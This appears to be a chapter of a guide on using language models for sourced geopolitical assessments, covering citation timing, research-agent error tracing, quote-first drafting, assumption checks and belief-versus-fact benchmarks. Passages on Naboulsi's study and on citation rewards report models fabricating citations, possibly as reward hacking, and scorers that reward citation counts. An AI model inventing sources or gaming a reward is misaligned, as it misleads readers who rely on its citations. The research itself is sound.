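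Language still seems to matter in larger models. The research group Policy Genome asked Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Russian chatbot Alice seven questions based on Russian disinformation narratives. It found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda, Euronews reported. Seven questions are too few to establish how large the effect is.

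The Kosovo organisation Action for Democratic Society and its fact-checking site Hibrid.info tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice with 100 prompts, all in English, on subjects such as Kosovo's independence, the legacy of the Balkan wars and Crimea. Mehmeti (2026), who led the research, reports in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* that most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and often worded their answers alike, although one is American and the other Chinese. Alice refused or evaded questions most often, particularly politically sensitive ones.

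The researchers then asked three of the questions from within six Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek responded fairly consistently. Although every prompt was in English, Alice replied in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others. Mehmeti stresses that the study does not establish any coordination between the chatbots' developers and political actors.

Language affects the search as well as the model. "Volnoye" is the Russian form of the village's name, and Ukrainian pages would probably call it Vilne. A search under the Russian spelling will tend to return Russian pages, so part of what looks like a data void may only be a gap in one language. An analyst can easily test for this by asking the same open question in each party's language, using that party's place names, and comparing the answers and sources. Where the answers differ, the model should attribute each version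 to the party that holds it, rather than endorse one itself, and look for a record that neither party controls.

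## Attaching each statement to a passage

Good sources don't help much if the model attaches them to the wrong statements. A model can cite an excellent page for a statement that claims more than the page supports, or leave the one statement that needed a source without any. How often this happens depends partly on when the model adds the citation. It may produce the citation from memory, add it while writing with the pages at hand, or search for it after the text is finished.

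### From memory, while writing, or afterwards

A chatbot without a search tool writes a citation the way it writes everything else, by predicting which words are likely to come next. For a famous treaty, the citation is usually correct because the training data mention the treaty often. For an obscure sanctions notice, the model may produce a citation in the usual format, with a plausible number and date, whether or not the notice exists.

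*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Nine of the versions had gone through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and converse. When the prompt asked these nine for at least two citations, the share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34 to 74 percent. The share was 45 percent when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations, so length explains only part of the rise.

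These rates probably overstate the everyday risk. A third of the questions had no correct citation by design, and another third concerned little-cited works. Naboulsi's preregistered checking procedure, before a later correction, gave a smaller rise, from 32 to 57 percent. The models tested were also far weaker than today's leading ones. Still, the result shows that the instruction "cite your sources" can do harm when the model has been given no sources.

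Most chatbots with search add citations as they write. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, splits them into passages and puts the best matches in the model's prompt, each with a number that the model can cite. Invented sources become rarer because each number refers to a page the system fetched. But the model generates the number like any other word, and nothing ensures that the passage supports the whole sentence. The sentence may combine a fact from passage 3 with something the model learned in training, and "[3]" doesn't show the reader which part came from the passage.

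Other systems let the model write a draft first, then search for a page to support each statement and attach what they find. This covers every sentence, including those the model would have left uncited, but it depends heavily on the search. A common kind of search ranks pages by how similar their subject matter is to the statement. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that this similarity ignores what the evidence shows. A search for support for "sanctions cut the country's oil exports" can return a report that exports held steady, because the report mentions the same sanctions and the same oil. A person or program therefore has to check that the page supports the sentence before attaching it. Even a page that passes this check can't have shaped the model's conclusion, because the model wrote the conclusion before the search.

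### What the comparison of methods found

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards. All but one used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored "correctness" by comparing a method's citations with the dataset's list of right answers, penalising wrong and missing citations. "Coverage" was the share of the listed sources that appeared in the answer. The table gives the results for the most elaborate method of each type.

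| Dataset | Citing while writing: correctness | Coverage | Citing afterwards: correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (short claims to verify) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ALCE (questions, short documents) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| LongBench-Cite (questions, long documents) | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which citing while writing gives more correct citations and citing afterwards covers more of the sources. Only the FEVER results show it clearly. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was about equal. Even on FEVER, a simpler method that retrieved pages and cited while writing scored 0.77 for correctness and 0.70 for coverage, close to the best result for citing afterwards. The gap between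 0.94 for correctness and 0.27 for coverage may therefore be due more to one method, which reasons step by step before citing, than to the timing.

Saxena and colleagues' measures are a little puzzling. They define coverage in almost the same words as recall, one of the two components of correctness, yet the method with 0.27 coverage on FEVER had a recall of 0.88. They also conclude that retrieval drives citation quality. This fits most of their results, but on ALCE the method that added citations afterwards without retrieval scored 0.88 for correctness, and the one with retrieval scored only 0.34. They don't explain this, so I would not rely much on the ALCE figures.

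Neither score measures support, since a citation can match the dataset's list even if the sentence misstates the source. The human ratings are more useful for this. Two university library staff with experience of checking AI citations judged whether the cited sources backed every claim in an answer. The sources did so in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work and citing during writing where precision matters most.

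In a geopolitical assessment, a wrong citation usually does more damage than a missing one, because readers can at least see when a sentence has no source. An analyst can combine methods by having the model cite passages it has already collected as it writes, then running a second pass to check each sentence against its passage and remove citations that don't support it.

### Where the errors enter

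Two experiments from 2026 examined the inner workings of deep research agents, which search many pages in a loop and write a long cited report. The experiments found different weak points, partly because one agent was a single small model and the others were teams of models.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop as an agent that wrote briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from a recent machine-learning paper, and the papers cited there counted as the right sources. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw. When the agent used search results, the sources supported 45 percent of the claims that cited them if the model saw the first 400 characters, roughly a short paragraph, and 58 percent if it saw 1,500. When Chaganti gave the agent the right papers instead, the longer excerpts raised support from 37 to 58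 percent, so at 1,500 characters having the right papers made no difference to how often the cited sources supported the agent's claims.

Chaganti's measure of coverage multiplies the share of claims that were supported by the share of the right papers that the agent cited. On search results, coverage rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 as the model saw more text. The search had found 43 percent of the right papers, and the agent cited more than nine in ten of those. Reading more of each page could not bring in the papers that the search had missed. An analyst should therefore give the model longer passages if an assessment misrepresents its sources, and fix the search if the assessment overlooks the key document.

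This result comes from one small model, with one random seed, writing about machine learning. An automatic scorer assessed whether the cited claims were supported. A second scorer disagreed with it on a quarter of the claims but found a similar rise, from 44 to 61 percent. The first 400 characters of a paper are mostly title and abstract, so the improvement may come from reaching the body of the paper rather than from reading more text. Official documents probably present the same problem, since the clause that defines who is subject to a sanctions order is rarely in the first paragraph. A support rate of 58 percent is also poor, because it leaves more than four in ten cited claims unsupported. Over half of all sentences had no citation, though some of those will not have needed one.

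In larger agents, information passes through several models before it reaches the report. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, took three leading open-source systems and checked sentences from each stage against what that stage had received. A sentence failed if the stage's inputs didn't support it or if its citations didn't match those in the inputs. They then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to a stage. The table shows the main stages of Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three.

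| Stage in AI-Q | Sampled output with an error | Final-report errors traced to the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from a single page | 3.8% | None reported |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher, notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator, final report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher errs most often, but most errors in the report are attributed to the orchestrator. The two columns differ partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. They also differ because the tracing method works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first stage where it detects an error. If the researcher leaves a citation off a note and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The orchestrator was therefore the last stage that could have caught 84.7 percent of the errors, but it didn't always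 introduce them.

About 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors in the final AI-Q reports were hallucinations, statements that its inputs didn't support. The rest were citation errors, in which the orchestrator used notes that had no citation, dropped citations, or kept too few to cover the sentence. In the second system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the internal number of another agent's notes, which readers can't open. The third, TrajectoryKit, ran on a much smaller model, and 95 percent of its errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

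Hirsch and colleagues based these traces on 20 research tasks and used a model judge, whose verdicts matched human annotators' in 76 percent of cases. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 3.8 and 70.8 percent is too wide for judge error to explain easily, so copying from a single page is much safer than combining several.

### Working from quotations

That gap is the best argument for extracting quotations before drafting. At this stage, the model only copies the relevant sentences from each page, word for word, and records where each came from. A simple program can then search the page for each quotation and reject any that doesn't appear there exactly, which catches invented quotations without needing a judge. The drafting step receives the quotations instead of summaries or notes.

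The evidence that quote-first drafting improves the finished report is indirect. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with extracts from the pages those notes cited, and ran the system on 50 questions. Citation recall, the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support, rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. These figures have standard errors of about 4 points, so chance could account for much of the rise. Citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their statement, rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Report quality hardly changed. The experiment changed what an existing system read, which is similar to quote-first drafting but not the same.

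Quotations can also mislead by leaving out necessary context, which caused the few errors among single-page extracts. In a news report, "the ministry said" may appear two sentences before a figure, so a quotation that starts at the figure presents the ministry's claim as fact. The model should quote enough to include the speaker, the date and any conditions. If the page is in another language, the model should keep the original words beside the translation.

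The quotations then go into a table with one row for each claim. Suppose an analyst asks about troop movements by Norland, an invented country, near its border district of Sarn.

| Claim | Passage | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry says up to 12,000 personnel will join an exercise in Sarn | "Up to 12,000 personnel will take part in exercises in Sarn district from 20 May." | Norland's defence ministry, press statement | 14 May |
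| About 300 more vehicles stood at the Sarn rail yard | "Some 300 vehicles that were absent on 15 May are visible at the rail yard." | Satellite company's report | Published 23 May, image taken 22 May |
| 12,000 troops have arrived | No source found | None | Searched 24 May |
| Norland is preparing to invade | No source found | None | Searched 24 May |

The date column needs both the event date and the publication date, because a report published today may describe last week's positions. A claim may need two passages, and a passage that contradicts the claim should go in the same row with a note saying so. A table is enough for a five-page assessment, but Rasheed and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for research agents, a permanent network of claims and evidence that programs can search and that records conflicts.

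Drafting from the table changes what the model can write. Without it, a model might produce this sentence:

> Norland has moved 12,000 troops to the Sarn border in preparation for an invasion [ministry statement, satellite report].

Both links work and both pages are relevant. But the ministry announced a maximum for a future exercise, the satellite company counted vehicles, and neither mentioned an invasion. With the table, the same sentence becomes:

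> Norland's defence ministry said on 14 May that up to 12,000 personnel would take part in exercises in Sarn district from 20 May [ministry statement]. A satellite image from 22 May shows about 300 vehicles at the Sarn rail yard that were not there a week earlier [satellite report]. I found no source for how many troops have arrived, or for preparations to invade.

The analyst may still conclude that an invasion is likely, but that conclusion now needs an argument of its own.

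The revised version also attaches citations to individual sentences. When a model puts all its links at the end of a paragraph, the reader has to guess which page supports which statement and can easily miss an unsupported one. A sentence that makes two claims causes the same problem, so the model should split it or place each citation directly after the words it supports. This makes the prose choppier, but I think it's worth it in an assessment that people will act on.

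Structured citations make the link even more exact. The model returns each piece of the answer with a separate record of the passage behind it, instead of typing a number or web address into its text. Anthropic's Citations API does this for documents that the developer supplies. It returns the cited passage and its position in the document, so an application can highlight the exact words when a reader clicks, and the reader doesn't have to search a forty-page sanctions regulation for the relevant line. The record shows where the passage is, but not whether it supports the sentence or whether the document was worth citing.

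Finally, the prompt needs to allow the model to answer "no source found". In Naboulsi's experiment, one prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve versions, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 68 percent under a plain prompt to 32 percent under this one. But a model that stops citing may omit real citations along with false ones, and may leave unsupported claims in the text without a link. The instruction should therefore cover the claim as well as the citation. Hirsch and colleagues similarly told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. That one sentence raised citation recall to 69.6 percent, about as much as the extracts did.

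When a model reports "No source found", it should also list where it looked, because an empty search can have several explanations, as it did for Volnoye.

### Training with citation rewards

The methods described so far work on a model that has already been trained. Developers can also train a model to cite better through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

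*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a way to train deep research agents and defines such a score. A program first checks what share of the citations point to passages the agent retrieved. A model judge then reads each claim beside its cited passages and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one, so the agent can't raise its score by citing only the claims that are easiest to support. The judge also checks whether the cited passages are relevant to the claim.

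The details of the scoring decide what the model learns. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a related formula:

citation reward = 0.6 × content score + 0.4 × structure score

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfect structure and no supported claims still gets 0.4. The judge is also instructed to count a statement as fully supported when the passage supports "most information" in it. A sentence with the right place and date but the wrong number of troops could meet that standard, even though the number may be the part that matters in a military assessment.

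*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by rewarding whole chains of evidence. The training questions need several steps, such as finding the minister who signed a treaty in the city where a certain general was born. A model breaks each question into short statements about the general, the city and the treaty. The agent earns credit for a statement only if its answer names the people and places involved, its cited pages fully support the statement, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. This credit makes up 30 percent of the maximum reward, and the agent receives it only when the final answer is also correct. The judge checks at most 20 cited pages, to stop the agent from collecting credit by citing everything it can find.

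On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find answers, the larger model scored 24.8 percent with this reward and 18.9 percent with a reward for correct answers alone. These scores measure whether the agent found the answer, not whether a reader could check each sentence. The reward isn't designed to ensure that either, because the judge compares each statement with all the cited pages together. A citation could therefore be attached to the wrong sentence without lowering the reward. The method also needs questions with known answers, and few questions about a government's intentions have them.

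The limit of 20 pages guards against rewarding a model simply for citing more. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on the surface features of citations, such as how many there were, without telling it whether the sources existed. It scored a post-trained model's answers higher than those of the same model before post-training in 86 percent of pairs, largely because they contained more citations. A developer who used a scorer like this as the reward would therefore encourage the model to add citations, whether or not the sources existed. Naboulsi considers it possible that such rewards led current models to fabricate citations, but says that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

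A judge that reads the sources can still be biased, and training can't correct for this because the model receives only the judge's score, not whether the citation was sound. If the judge tends to reject sound citations, the model gets little reward for them and may learn to hedge or cite less. If the judge accepts weak citations, the model may learn to cite pages that are merely on the right topic.

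In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC measured these two kinds of bias. They gave eight judges the same 624 claim-citation pairs, many with deliberate errors. The sources supported about 115 of the claims. Two of the judges had nearly the same F1, the combined accuracy score that Forum AI also used, but erred in opposite directions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

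| Judge | F1 on support | Sound citations rejected (of about 115) | Unsupported citations accepted (of about 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | About 54 | About 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | About 21 | About 71 |

Used as rewards, the two judges would push a model in different directions, even though their F1 scores are similar. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main fault of the eight judges is being too strict. All of them were too strict on the simpler question of whether a source was relevant, but on support the conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B much better than GPT-5.4-mini. Judges with very different prices performed about equally well on support.

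The PwC group didn't train a model with any of these judges, so the effect on a trained model has been argued for but not tested. They tested the judges on a single long document covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, none of them a current conflict. Six models proposed the labels that counted as correct, and a human reviewer checked them. Two of those six models were also among the eight judges tested.

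For an organisation that wants to train a model on its own assessments, the sensible first step is to have analysts label a few hundred claims, each paired with its citations, then run the judge on the same set and count the two kinds of error separately. This check is also worthwhile when the judge is used only to pick the best of several drafts, because analysts will then see only the drafts its bias favours.

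## Marking facts, assumptions and judgments in the text

Even after the model has attached a passage to every factual statement, some sentences in a draft have no source, and many of them never will. If an analyst concludes from Norland's exercise and its 300 extra vehicles that an invasion is likely, that conclusion comes from the analyst, not from the ministry or the satellite company. Labels show the reader where the draft goes beyond its sources.

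A model will label facts, assumptions and judgments in any text on request. Most of the effort should go into finding the unstated assumptions, which is much harder.

### From a draft to a labelled text

Marking a text begins with splitting its sentences into separate statements, because one sentence can contain several kinds. For example, "Norland, confident of its navy, has moved six patrol ships to the strait" combines a fact about ships with a judgment about confidence, so no single label fits the whole sentence. Words that limit a statement, such as "probably" or "the ministry says", have to stay with it after the split.

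Each statement then gets one of the four labels: reported fact, attributed claim, assumption or judgment. If the choice is unclear, it helps to ask what a reader could confirm from the cited page. A statement can usually be cut if it has no support and no conclusion depends on it.

The label also depends on the text around the statement. "The navy can sustain patrols" is a judgment in a naval study that derives it from fuel, crews and repairs, but an assumption in a memo that relies on it without arguing for it.

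Next come the judgments. For each one, the writer asks "What must be true for this claim to hold?", a question that eCampusOntario's *Identifying Assumptions*, a chapter of an open textbook, recommends to students, and writes down every answer, including the obvious ones. This tends to bring back what the draft already says, so a further question is worth adding: if all of those answers were true and the judgment still turned out wrong, what would have happened? A prompt for the whole procedure might read:

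> Split the draft into single statements and number them. Label each one as a reported fact, an attributed claim, an assumption or a judgment. For each judgment, list everything that must be true for it to follow, including things the draft does not mention. Then suppose all of this is true but the judgment still turns out wrong, and describe what happened. Do not change the wording of the draft.

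The last instruction is there because a model that improves the text while labelling it can hide faults the labels would have exposed.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts call the search for unstated premises a key assumptions check. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the RAND Corporation, list it among the techniques that American agencies use most. It has four steps:

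1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone involved can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what would show each of them to be false.

A key assumptions check is most useful at the start of a project, according to *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique. Analysts should also run it before they finalise a judgment, and when a group has worked on a subject for so long that its view may have become fixed. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a version in which analysts bring in outsiders and sort the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

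The idea of marking assumptions is older than the current rules on analysis. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, taught analysts to call the assumptions behind an argument "linchpins" (a linchpin keeps a wheel on its axle) and insisted that analysts state them explicitly, according to the *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). He chose such terms because many of his colleagues disliked academic ones.

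There is little evidence that the check improves forecasts. Artner and colleagues interviewed analysts and managers in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how structured techniques affected their work. The few experiments they found tested other techniques and had mixed results. In one pair of experiments, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and made little difference in the other. Some academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate left people more confident in the view they already preferred. Artner and colleagues' own small review found that papers using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, but careful analysts may be more likely to use these techniques in the first place.

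Analysts' most common complaint about these techniques is that they take too long. A model can list twenty premises in a few seconds, but some of the benefit may be lost if it came from people arguing about the list. The model that wrote the draft is also a poor choice to check it for missing premises, because whatever led it to omit a premise may do so again. Giving the draft to a different model, or at least to a fresh conversation, is an easy precaution.

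### A memo about a strait

The following memo is invented, along with its countries, figures and sources. Norland lies beside the Osk Strait. Its rival Teland, which has no warships, trades through the strait. On 3 June an analyst asks a model whether Norland will close the strait to Teland's shipping within 60 days, which means by 2 August. The model writes ten sentences:

> Norland's navy moved six patrol ships to the port of Hald, beside the Osk Strait, on 28 May [satellite report]. On 30 May it warned shipping of live firing in the strait's northern lane until 31 July [navigation warning]. The defence ministry calls the deployment an exercise [press statement]. A law of 12 May allows the navy to stop and search foreign merchant ships in the strait [text of the law]. About 40 percent of Teland's seaborne imports pass through the strait [Teland's customs data]. Teland bought 6 percent of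 Norland's exports last year [Norland's trade data]. Norland's leadership accepts the loss of that trade. Its navy can sustain patrols. The deployment is preparation for stopping Teland's ships. Norland will probably close the strait to Teland's shipping within 60 days.

Every link in the draft supports its sentence. The links stop after the sixth sentence, but the tone stays the same. A hurried reader could easily mistake the trade data, which show only how large the trade is, for evidence of what the leadership accepts.

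In the labelled version, the last column gives the source of each fact or claim and the statements behind each judgment.

| No. | Label | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported fact | The navy moved six patrol ships to Hald on 28 May. | Satellite report |
| 2 | Reported fact | On 30 May the navy warned of live firing in the northern lane until 31 July. | Navigation warning |
| 3 | Attributed claim | The defence ministry says the deployment is an exercise. | Press statement |
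| 4 | Reported fact | A law of 12 May allows the navy to stop and search foreign merchant ships in the strait. | Text of the law |
| 5 | Reported fact | About 40 percent of Teland's seaborne imports pass through the strait. | Teland's customs data |
| 6 | Reported fact | Teland bought 6 percent of Norland's exports last year. | Norland's trade data |
| 7 | Assumption | The leadership accepts the lost trade. | None; 6 gives only the size of the trade |
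| 8 | Assumption | The navy can sustain patrols. | None |
| 9 | Judgment | The deployment is preparation for stopping Teland's ships. | 1, 2 and 4, against 3 |
| 10 | Judgment | Norland will probably close the strait to Teland's shipping within 60 days. | 5, 7, 8 and 9 |

The table makes some weaknesses easier to see. Statement 9 contradicts the ministry, but a real exercise would also produce some of its evidence, namely the ships in port and the warning about live firing. Only the new law clearly fits a closure better than an exercise. Statement 7 covers only the 6 percent of exports that go to Teland, but a closure might also frighten away other countries' ships, and the leadership may be less willing to accept that.

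The memo also depends on a third assumption, that no outside navy will escort ships through the strait. Neither the draft nor the table states it. When the analyst asks what must be true for statement 10 to follow, the answers are mostly statements 7, 8 and 9 again. The other question is more useful for finding the missing assumption. Suppose the leadership accepts the loss, the navy can keep patrolling, and the ships really are there to stop Teland's, yet Teland's freighters are still sailing through on 2 August. Most likely another country has sent warships to escort them, and Norland's patrol ships have let them pass. This assumption is easy to miss because all ten sentences in the draft are about Norland or Teland.

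This kind of question can go on producing answers indefinitely. A storm could wreck the harbour at Hald, or the government could fall. The fourth step of the key assumptions check keeps the list short. An assumption should stay if it could realistically fail within the 60 days and if its failure would change the judgment. The assumption about escorts meets both conditions, so it becomes statement 11, and the memo can now end like this:

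> We judge that Norland will probably close the strait to Teland's shipping by 2 August. This assumes that the leadership accepts the lost trade, that the navy can sustain patrols, and that no outside navy will escort ships. We have not checked the last two. If a large navy announced escorts, we would consider a closure unlikely.

Shortening the memo can remove the words that mark judgments and assumptions. A model asked for a headline might write "Norland to close Osk Strait as navy gathers at Hald", which drops the word "probably" and all three assumptions. Reformatting hid an inference in much the same way in the Chinese ship report. Assumptions and weak judgments also come to be treated as facts gradually, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends periodic reviews of the information behind an assessment to keep them from "becoming fact over time".

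The numbers in the table offer some protection. The writer can tell the model to keep each statement's number and label in every summary or new format. A simple program can then flag any version that contains statement 10 without statements 7, 8 and 11. If a version has room for only one assumption, it should include the one most likely to fail, as in "Norland will probably close the strait by 2 August, unless an outside navy escorts ships."

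### Toulmin's parts of an argument

A list of assumptions shows what a judgment depends on, but not how the evidence leads to the judgment. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, which make that reasoning explicit.

| Part | What it does | In the strait memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion at issue | Norland will close the strait |
| Grounds | Give the evidence for the claim | The patrol ships and the new law |
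| Warrant | Gives the rule, often unstated, that makes the evidence relevant | A state that sends ships to a strait and gives them new powers means to use those powers |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Past cases in which states did so (the memo gives none) |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim's strength or scope | "Probably", and only for Teland's shipping |
| Rebuttal | Says when the claim may not hold | An outside navy escorts the ships |

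The grounds are usually reported facts or attributed claims, and the claim is a judgment. Unstated assumptions tend to appear in the warrant or, in negated form, in the rebuttal. Here the warrant is weak, because governments also acquire powers they never use, and the memo gives no backing for it. The four labels didn't expose this gap: a reader can accept all five reported facts and still reject the rule that connects them to the conclusion.

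*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores arguments in these six parts, as a graph of statements joined by links. Each link has a type, so a warrant can connect only to a claim and backing only to a warrant. The graph has two layers. Before the analysis starts, a language model extracts arguments from the uploaded documents and stores them in the "corpus graph", which then stays fixed. The analyst builds a new argument in the "inquiry graph", using pieces from the corpus graph or writing new ones.

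Only the analyst can change the inquiry graph. The model can suggest evidence, a missing warrant or a rebuttal, but these stay outside the argument until the analyst accepts them. Each statement is labelled as coming from the documents or added later, along with its source and whether the analyst has confirmed, questioned or rejected it. Because the corpus graph stays fixed, several analysts can build competing arguments on the same evidence and compare them.

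The analyst's control is incomplete because a model built the corpus graph beneath the inquiry graph. If the model dropped "the ministry says" when it extracted a statement, the corpus graph contains the ministry's claim as evidence, without attribution. The analyst can mark the error in the inquiry graph, but only after noticing it. The model also makes the first guess at whether each piece of evidence supports or opposes a claim, although the analyst can overrule it.

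To demonstrate GroundWork, Vink and colleagues used it to ask whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth permanent magnets within five years. They supplied five public reports, including two from the Government Accountability Office and one from the Department of Energy. The analyst in the scenario enters two judgments, that the country can close the gap and that it cannot. GroundWork then produces a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each judgment, sorted so that the evidence that best separates the two judgments comes first.

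Very little of the evidence separated the two judgments. Dependence on China, limited domestic production and a shortage of refining capacity are real, but both judgments start from them. The reports also list ways to expand production, without showing that anyone could build and scale up new plants in five years. The analyst concludes that the reports establish the country's exposure but can't support a stable judgment either way, and records the construction milestones that would change this. An ordinary summary with good citations could have listed the same facts without showing that they don't answer the question.

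A medical scenario in the same paper shows how an unstated warrant can be overlooked when a claim has plenty of evidence. Sixteen pieces of evidence supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and four opposed it. But twelve of the sixteen came from mouse studies, and no source stated the assumption that results in mice carry over to people. GroundWork marked that warrant as inferred, so the analyst could question it directly. The analyst then narrowed the claim to mice.

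Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios to show what the system can do, so the scenarios aren't evidence that analysts reach better judgments with it. The expert study had four participants, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and none from intelligence or foreign affairs. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks and showed each the system in a single session of about an hour, but didn't compare it with an ordinary chatbot.

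The participants recognised the parts of the argument from their own work, but pointed out that the graph doesn't show how much weight each source should have. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower court rulings. In a geopolitical assessment, an Admiralty grade beside each piece of evidence could show this weight.

Two of the limitations of GroundWork that Vink and colleagues acknowledge matter a great deal for a memo like the one about the strait. GroundWork has limited support for conditional claims, such as "Norland will close the strait, provided that no outside navy escorts ships." It also assumes a fixed collection of documents, which suits a five-year question about magnets better than a crisis in which new reports arrive every hour. For a ten-sentence memo, the numbered table serves most of the same purposes.

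### Whether models can tell belief from fact

A model that labels statements has to distinguish whether something is true from whether somebody believes or assumes it. The main test of this is KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 models on it.

In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes because the user has just said so. Half of the 1,000 statements are true and half are false. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of answering the question, according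 to Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025).

Models did much better with other people's beliefs. When the sentence began "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent for the newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) and by 15.5 percent for older ones. That is reassuring for attributed claims, which have the same form. But a model that recognises in a quiz that a belief is Mary's may still drop "the ministry says" when it writes a report, as Mistral's answer about Volnoye showed.

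Nguyen and Salim (2026) found in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that the trouble with first-person beliefs depends heavily on wording. They gave ten openly available models the same task with 18 different phrases in place of "I believe". On average, accuracy was higher on true statements than on false ones by 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", accuracy averaged 14 points higher on false statements.

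Nguyen and Salim argue that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking. A model judge classified samples of the models' written reasoning, and about 43 percent mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, answers based on such reasoning were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. The researchers then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed that the user held the belief when the statement was false.

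| Wording | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 57% | 81% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 39% | 62% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 72% | 81% |

Forbidding fact-checking helped with every wording. The right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also raise these scores, but the size of the effect fits the researchers' explanation. They also looked for the cause inside the models by reducing each model's attention to the disputed statement while it answered. This raised one small model's accuracy on false statements from 59 to 71 percent and did little for the others.

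The same confusion could arise when an analyst writes "I assume that no outside navy will escort ships." A model that has just read about a planned escort may dispute the assumption or quietly replace it instead of recording it. The analyst also needs the news about the escort, but as a separate result. Running two passes is therefore safer, one to record and label the assumptions exactly as stated and another to look for evidence against each of them. The second pass matters because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, an instruction not to check facts can also suppress corrections that the user needs.

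It is uncertain how well these results apply to geopolitical work. KaBLE's statements are clearly true or false, but the assumptions in a forecast usually aren't. The models Suzgun and colleagues tested are older than today's leading ones, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models from the leading companies. Neither study asked a model to label sentences in its own writing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

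When an analyst gives a model no instructions about labels, its behaviour depends partly on its developer's rules. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that models should default to objectivity, be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

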